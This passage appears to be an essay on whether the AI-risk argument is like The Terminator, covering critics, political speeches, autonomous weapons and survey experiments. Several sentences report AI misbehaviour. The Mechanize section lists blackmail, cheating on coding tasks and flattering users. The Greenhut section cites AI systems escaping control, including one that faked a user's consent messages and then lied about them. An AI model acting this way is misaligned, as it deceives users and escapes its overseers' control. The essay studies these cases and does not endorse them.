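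The military setting may even strengthen the comparison. In the third film, we learn that the heroes of the second only delayed Skynet by destroying the research behind it. Yglesias finds this realistic, because the American military wouldn't abandon such research while Russia and China continued theirs. The AI-risk argument doesn't depend on an army, but many of its defenders worry about competition. Yudkowsky told Harris that he didn't think alignment was impossible, but he feared that somebody would finish a careless version of AI two years before anyone could finish a safe one.

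### Is it dishonest to deny the resemblance?

The original post accused people who deny the resemblance of motivated reasoning. It called them "fundamentally dishonest" for saying that AI risk isn't like the film because the film seems silly and they don't want AI risk to seem silly too. A commenter named Mauricio replied that busy people decide quickly whether an idea is worth engaging with, and that many machine-learning engineers and technology policy staff are already sceptical. Since the film and the argument are alike in some ways and different in others, a speaker can stress the differences without saying anything false.

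In the follow-up, skluug conceded that the accusation had been too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective and people often make the case for AI risk before a patient discussion is possible. Another commenter had objected that the label "AI risk" also covers biased algorithms and mass surveillance. skluug conceded this too and explained that the post was only about existential risks from misalignment.

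Yglesias's suggestion avoids most of the difficulty. His imaginary safety researcher, asked whether the job is about something like the Terminator, says "Basically!", rules out androids with shotguns, and then describes a defence system that decides humanity is the real threat. This works because the listener could be asking about murderous androids or about Skynet, the film's defence system. A listener who means the androids has probably rounded the argument to a cliché, but one who means Skynet may not have.

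### Does it matter that the idea appeared in fiction first?

Some critics treat the resemblance as a reason to reject the argument. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) traces the worry to post-war science fiction, including a minor Arthur C. Clarke story from 1965. The blog describes it as the belief that a sufficiently complex system will spontaneously become superintelligent and acquire human traits such as vengefulness, a need to dominate and an overpowering survival instinct. An article in Communications of the ACM dismisses the fear that robots are coming to take over as an "anthropomorphic conceit borne of endless Hollywood blockbusters".

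The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that writers depicted aeroplanes and travel to the moon before either existed. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Unlike real ones, his bombs went on burning for days, but someone who had dismissed nuclear weapons because the idea came from Wells would have been badly mistaken. Fiction turned out to be right in these cases, but there must be many more where it didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that we can't learn much from how often a subject appears in fiction.

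The origin of a belief can still matter. If someone expects an AI catastrophe only because of a film, pointing this out removes their reason for expecting it. But it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely than it was before anyone saw the film, and it doesn't refute a separate argument about goals and power.

Scott Alexander made a related reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Chiang had suggested that Silicon Valley billionaires fear an AI that stops at nothing because they behave that way themselves. Alexander answered that anyone can invent such a story about any belief. As a parody, he wrote that nuclear physicists "became obsessed" with chain reactions because one thing had led to another in their own careers until cities were in ruins. He added that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford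 and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that the technology industry became interested later. Several readers thought Alexander had misread Chiang and that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. Another noted that refuting Chiang's reasoning doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

West Coast Stat Views rejects the AI-risk argument for its origins and also rounds it to a cliché, although the first doesn't require the second. The blog's version includes vengefulness, which is not part of the argument, and describes self-preservation as a trait that appears by itself, whereas the argument gives a reason for it.

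### Forecasts with film plots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it is "silly" to dismiss the worry as science fiction, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. But in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in Understanding AI in August 2024, he argues that the scenarios are too simple. He compares them with the film *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and about six colleagues build a codebreaking machine and succeed after a sudden insight in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked on the project and refined their methods over months.

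Lee finds the same sudden turning point in Bostrom's account of an AI that improves itself to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. He replies that AI already helps to build AI, and no such jump has happened. In a paper on its Llama 3.1 models, Meta mentioned more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to filter or generate training data. The number of people Meta credited still rose, from around 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1.

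He also doubts that a single AI would take over, because companies run many copies of each model for different customers. A person would lose at chess to the best software, but the game would be much fairer if equally good software were helping them. He also sees no need to give AI systems broad goals. A self-driving car can decide to cross a double yellow line to get round a parked vehicle while its passenger still chooses the destination.

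Lee's criticism is mostly fair and not a case of rounding. He quotes Bostrom directly and recognizes that Karnofsky and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks expect something slower, involving billions of AI systems. The resemblance to films adds little to his case, since real events are occasionally sudden and sometimes depend on a few people. His case depends mainly on his claims about how companies build and use AI.

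Those claims have problems too. One reader replied that self-improvement dominates only once AI has removed the last human bottlenecks, so a gradual start doesn't rule out a rapid finish. The reader also argued that companies and armies that keep a person in charge will lose to rivals that don't. Lee remarked that every powerful system he could think of forgets what it was doing after each ride or conversation, but this is out of date, because AI agents now work on long tasks largely by themselves. He comes closest to rounding the argument to a cliché when he suggests that the slower scenarios rest on an intuition that AI will have human traits such as greed and ambition. He doesn't discuss instrumental convergence, which is a different reason to expect AI systems to gain resources.

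### Rejecting the argument on its own terms

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book without bringing up Hollywood at all. They have a stake in whether the book is right, since they published the piece on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and begin it by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. They fairly report the book's thesis that current training methods would give future AIs preferences very different from ours, and that once those AIs were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

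The essay mainly criticises the book for lacking evidence. The book's chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. Its online appendix does list real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, so they don't suggest alien motives. In *Mechanize Work’s essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. points to odder behaviour, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals. S.K. adds that human motives wouldn't be very reassuring, given what people did in Nazi Germany.

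Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendliness of today's chatbots because companies trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, we could suspect that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone. Both sides have a point. An observation favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first, and a chatbot trained to be friendly will probably act friendly whatever its underlying goals are. But friendly behaviour in situations the training never covered is somewhat more likely if alignment is easy, so it should count for something. S.K. objects that no current model could take over, so we learn little from the fact that none has tried.

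The two sides also disagree about whether evolution is a good analogy for training an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream, and that the results of training an AI are just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues consider it crucial that evolution could act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think upbringing is a better analogy, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter on a forum copy of their essay replied that trainers choose a measure of success and a simple rule for updating the network, not the individual connections, and that the measure and the rule together would easily fit into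 DNA.

The remaining dispute is over whether people get only one try at controlling a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that any method must work the first time, because a failure would be fatal. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. People could find and fix problems during that period, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. responds with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company improves its models step by step and still ends up with a misaligned one. A scenario can show how gradual improvement could fail, but not that it probably would. Yudkowsky himself made this point about fiction in 2007.

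None of this rounds the book's argument to a cliché, although Barnett and colleagues do write once of AIs hiding "malicious motives", which the book's thesis doesn't require. They also compare the book's methods to theology, but they explain that they mean it makes untestable claims about ultrapowerful beings that lead to a choice between success and extinction. They warn readers against dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares as religious leaders.

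Their objections apply more to the book than to AI-risk arguments in general. Another commenter called alien preferences a red herring, because one superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Someone else replied that this might be a good argument but wasn't Yudkowsky and Soares's. A milder review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

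## What does the comparison do to public debate?

Barnett and colleagues wrote a long essay to dispute one book. But in most public debate, people mention *The Terminator* in a sentence or a headline, and for quite different reasons.

The cryptographer Matthew Green used the comparison as a joke around the time of the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. He complained that the AI safety community seemed to consist of people with potentially fixable worries about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times", and asked whether this was really the limit of anyone's vision. The joke is about where a worry came from and contains no claim to discuss, so anyone who wants to answer it has to change the subject first.

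Drezner, a political scientist who has written about pop culture, took Green's question seriously in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He answered that human history offers few examples of world-ending events, and even fewer in which the threat came from a new technology. People judge by the examples that come to mind, so experts and the public both use fictional ones, and Drezner was surprised only that they don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

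Drezner's own examples include people who were sincere. Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, warned in the Financial Times about companies racing to build "God-like AI". He used *Jurassic Park* to make his point, along with a real-world comparison to risky research on viruses. The rapper Snoop Dogg, who had heard about the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google to speak freely, said that AIs had their own minds and were going to start doing their own thing, and asked whether we were in a movie. His remark roughly describes misalignment and is closer to the AI-risk argument than Green's joke. Drezner explains why people use a film to describe a danger they already believe in, but he doesn't show that they got the belief from the film.

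In 2019, shortly before *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened, BBC News reported that AI researchers were dreading it. According to Futurism's *AI Researchers Hate The "Terminator" Movies With a Passion*, they feared it would make people irrationally afraid of AI, much as *Jaws* had made people afraid to go in the water. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told the BBC that the films didn't match how people build AI systems, and that "we are very far from super-intelligent AI systems". Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath saw some good in getting people to think about autonomous weapons. She also thought AI was already helping to destroy democracies.

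Only the first of Bengio's two reasons still holds. Steven Greenhut reports in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026) that by September 2026 Bengio was warning that AI could already hack and persuade well enough to seriously harm people. A speaker who rejects the Terminator comparison because the technology is far away will need another reason once it arrives.

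Greenhut was answering a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He joked about building a bunker. He also wrote that a British report on 1,664 incidents of AI systems escaping control in 2026 read like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware. In one incident, an AI inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent, then told the user they had written them. Despite his headline, Greenhut never argued that the researcher was wrong. He used the film mostly for tone, and his main subject was regulation. He argued that officials who struggle to modernize a motor-vehicle department's computers have no hope of controlling such systems. He then passed on several ways an AI agent had told him AI might cause a catastrophe, including lethal pathogens.

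Later that month, after a White House meeting with technology executives, US Vice President JD Vance used the film to reassure people. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he thinks many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, with terminators taking over the nuclear weapons and robots running around killing people. "That's just not gonna happen," he said. He acknowledged some risks, such as careless developers and models that help hackers break into computer systems.

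Vance may well be right about what many Americans imagine, though he cited no survey. But he did not address the possibility that an AI with those hacking skills might use them for a purpose its makers never intended, as OpenAI's agents had done on a small scale at Hugging Face in July. His audience heard him refute only a caricature of the argument. Drexler says the same thing happened to molecular manufacturing.

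The Terminator films have not kept the AI-risk argument out of politics. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested in December that this risk worried him. Earlier that week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control. Nobody can tell whether ministers would have said such things sooner without the films.

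### Killer robots are a separate question

World leaders mixed the loss of human control over AI with killer robots at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres brought a new UN science brief about AI agents, misalignment and the loss of human control. He asked for "responsible pacing of AI" and said that killer robots must have no place in our future. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) recounts that less than an hour later, US President Donald Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI. Trump said that the people who had once predicted everyone would be dead in 12 years from global warming were now saying "that robots are going to attack us".

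The 2018 UN climate report that Trump had in mind did not say everyone would die. So he replaced two arguments with weaker ones in a single speech, and a listener can't tell from the speech alone whether he had rounded each to a cliché or was attacking straw men. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that one of the two leaders had turned the issue into a science-fiction movie and the other into a "nonissue", when the interesting debate was about which mechanisms would keep powerful autonomous systems under control.

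Guterres's killer robots are weapons, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes how the campaign group Human Rights Watch sorts them by how much control people keep. People select the targets and decide to attack when a human is "in the loop". The machine does both when a human is "on the loop", but a person can override it. When a human is "out of the loop", the machine acts without anyone's input. Critics object that autonomous weapons may be prone to accidents, that nobody can hold a machine responsible for hitting the wrong target, and that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity.

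None of these objections depends on misalignment. A weapon could do exactly what its commander wanted and still violate human dignity. The AI-risk argument doesn't depend on weapons either, since a treaty banning them wouldn't stop an AI from gaining power through hacking or persuasion. The two subjects overlap if somebody gives weapons to a misaligned AI, which is roughly what happens in the film.

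The image of the android can distort the debate about weapons too. Bode and Huelss, who study how autonomous weapons affect international norms, object to talk of humanoid monsters because it presents these weapons as a problem for the future, or one that may never arrive. Armed forces already use weapons with automated and autonomous features, and these look nothing like androids. Defence officials also describe future war as a world of Terminators, according to *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, a short article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. This may draw attention away from duller uses of AI, such as processing data and supporting decisions.

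Newspapers make this worse with their pictures. Good Authority's *the skynet factor* collects examples from coverage of a UN experts' meeting on autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used an image from *The Terminator*. Editors also use the film for stories about AI in general. In October 2026, Euronews published *Сценарий «Терминатора»* ("The Terminator scenario"), an article on how realistic an AI apocalypse is. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation on British coverage of AI as an existential risk, Horváthová (2025) remarks that news stories often refer to fiction, but she gives no count at that point.

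Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternative pictures by human artists, objects to illustrating AI with glowing brains as well as Terminators. According to AIhub, the project argues, among other things, that such pictures remove responsibility from the people who make the technology. The AI-risk argument is about what developers build and how they train it, and a picture of a robot alone on a battlefield leaves those developers out. Nadibaidze (2024), in *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, also wants alternatives to the humanoid robot in pictures of military AI. Menadue (2017), in *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, is more favourable to the films and thinks their killer robots can help the real debate about autonomous weapons.

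### What experiments have measured

Most people have at least come across the Terminator image. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic (2020)*, a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't separate films from the other two. Neither figure measures what people concluded from what they saw.

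Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron hadn't made the Terminator films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him as "continually struck" by their influence on the debate. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a similar idea in a 2018 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarized in Good Authority.

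In the survey, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans answered questions about autonomous weapons and about which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when answering the weapons questions. The survey also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

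The label made no significant difference, and neither did the order of the questions in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. This link was stronger when the film questions came first, but only for the most dedicated viewers. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction.

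With about 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a difference of five or six percentage points between the halves on a yes-or-no question, so the survey could have missed a small effect. The result for heavy viewers is also hard to interpret because they chose their own films, and people who distrust machines may enjoy stories in which machines go wrong. The effect of question order among heavy viewers is better evidence that the films matter, but it comes from a small part of the sample.

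Carpenter had earlier found that Americans' support for a campaign to ban the weapons stayed the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it neutrally. But she thought the phrase affected media coverage. If so, the image may influence editors more than readers.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz reports in *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A claim about what a weapon is for gives people a reason to change their minds, which a frightening name may not.

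An experiment on AI in general found a similar pattern. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer, Paintsil and co-authors, 2021) used a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read text that framed AI as social progress, and others read text that framed it as Pandora's box. The text appeared with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, or with no pictures. Participants then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI. Those who read the social progress text were more supportive of AI than those who read the Pandora's box text, but the pictures made no difference.

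Seeing a picture once is weak exposure to a film that people may have watched several times. Brewer and co-authors suggest in a later study that news, science fiction and conversation may reinforce one another, which a single exposure wouldn't capture. Appel and colleagues tested a stronger exposure. They showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film, and those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoids afterward. This is some evidence that a film can give people a concept, but the concept was of humanoid robots, which the AI-risk argument doesn't need.

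None of these experiments tests the complaint about rounding. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons or wants to ban AI may understand the AI-risk argument perfectly well or not at all. To test for rounding, researchers would have to give people the argument and ask them to repeat it.

Researchers could test the effect of the comparison by adapting the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI? (2026)*, in which participants state their views on AI before and after reading a packet of material. The packets describe either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like language, and a further group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks. In the adapted version, researchers could give two groups the same statement of the AI-risk argument, mention *The Terminator* to only one of them, and count how many people in each then say that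 the machines would hate us.

### What speakers do about it

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky says his stock reply to people who bring up *The Terminator* is "Well, no, not exactly," followed by an explanation that he tries to avoid the fallacy in the title. He reports that some people laugh and understand right away, while others defend their example. The reply is accurate, but it moves the conversation from AI to the proper use of fiction before the listener has heard any premise about an AI's goals.

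Yglesias and skluug would accept the comparison and correct it. This starts from something the listener already knows, but it requires further explanation. A guest on a long podcast can say "like Skynet, without the androids" and go on to explain instrumental convergence, but on the evening news an editor may cut everything after "like Skynet."

Other speakers choose a different analogy, as Piper did with Philip Morris. Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize writers who criticized Yudkowsky and Soares, argued in 2024 against most of these too. He listed ten, including Stuart Russell's superior alien species, Hinton's nuclear weapons and skluug's *Terminator*. He objects that people constantly mistake such comparisons for arguments, often as the speaker intends, and come away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave although nobody has given them a credible model of it.

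Barnett accepts that an analogy can explain a new idea or create a mental image, but neither use makes it good evidence. An analogy can also be one of many cases used to estimate how often things go wrong, but whoever makes the estimate has to look for all the relevant cases, not only the frightening ones.

Barnett's best example is the chimpanzee. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear your face off when grown. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough if Cotra wanted to show only that misalignment is possible, but to show that it is likely, she would have to explain why an AI resembles a chimpanzee more than a dog, and her argument would then rest entirely on that explanation.

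A commenter replied that Cotra's interviewer had raised the rival view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that most well-informed optimists don't think of AI that way, and that the comparison looked to him like a straw man of their position.

Another commenter thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy because most people need something concrete. The commenter suggested always pairing an analogy with a plausible rival and saying where AI falls between them. Barnett himself described AIs that companies deliberately shape to fill human roles and that befriend hundreds of millions of people, and he admitted that the description was "deliberately evocative". He called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but a third commenter objected that it was no more a model than the analogies were.

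Barnett is right that comparisons to chimpanzees or Skynet can't show that a catastrophe is likely. He asks speakers to give specific arguments instead, which for AI risk means stating the premises. This is the most accurate approach, but probably the hardest to follow for someone with thirty seconds and no background.

Yudkowsky had considered that kind of listener long before, in *“I don’t know”*, an edited instant-messaging conversation that he published on 21 December 2006. If a speaker is asked how many apples are on an unfamiliar tree and answers "10 to 1,000", the answer is honest, but a listener who isn't used to thinking in probabilities may think the speaker knows something about the tree. Yudkowsky advised remembering that words mean whatever they bring to the listener's mind. Unless you want to teach people to reason from scratch, he said, all you can do is "say whatever creates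 the least inaccurate image".

He wasn't talking about AI, and his advice doesn't favour either side of the dispute over the film. Mentioning Skynet may help a listener who thinks AI risk means a chatbot being rude, but one who would picture Schwarzenegger with a shotgun is better off without it. The speaker has to find out which kind of listener they have, and can ask what the film brings to mind.

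A speaker could also abuse this advice by deciding that the audience can't follow the truth and frightening it instead. A LessWrong commenter once remarked that, if manipulation were allowed, the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on films like *The Terminator* were a pretty good start, and imagined a stage show in which a robot nails an actor to a cross. Yudkowsky's standard rules out such manipulation because it would leave the audience with a less accurate image than before.

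Yudkowsky and Soares had a whole book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to state their premises. *Resources for Introduction* explains that the book covers the entire core argument and that its online supplements answer common questions. One supplement answers the objection that AI risk is just science fiction, with the replies about aeroplanes and H. G. Wells, and readers who never thought of *The Terminator* can skip it.

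They still told stories, though, with talking aliens and a fictional AI called Mink. A new story has an advantage over *The Terminator* because no reader comes to it already picturing an android. But a reader in a hurry can still mistake Mink for Skynet under another name.
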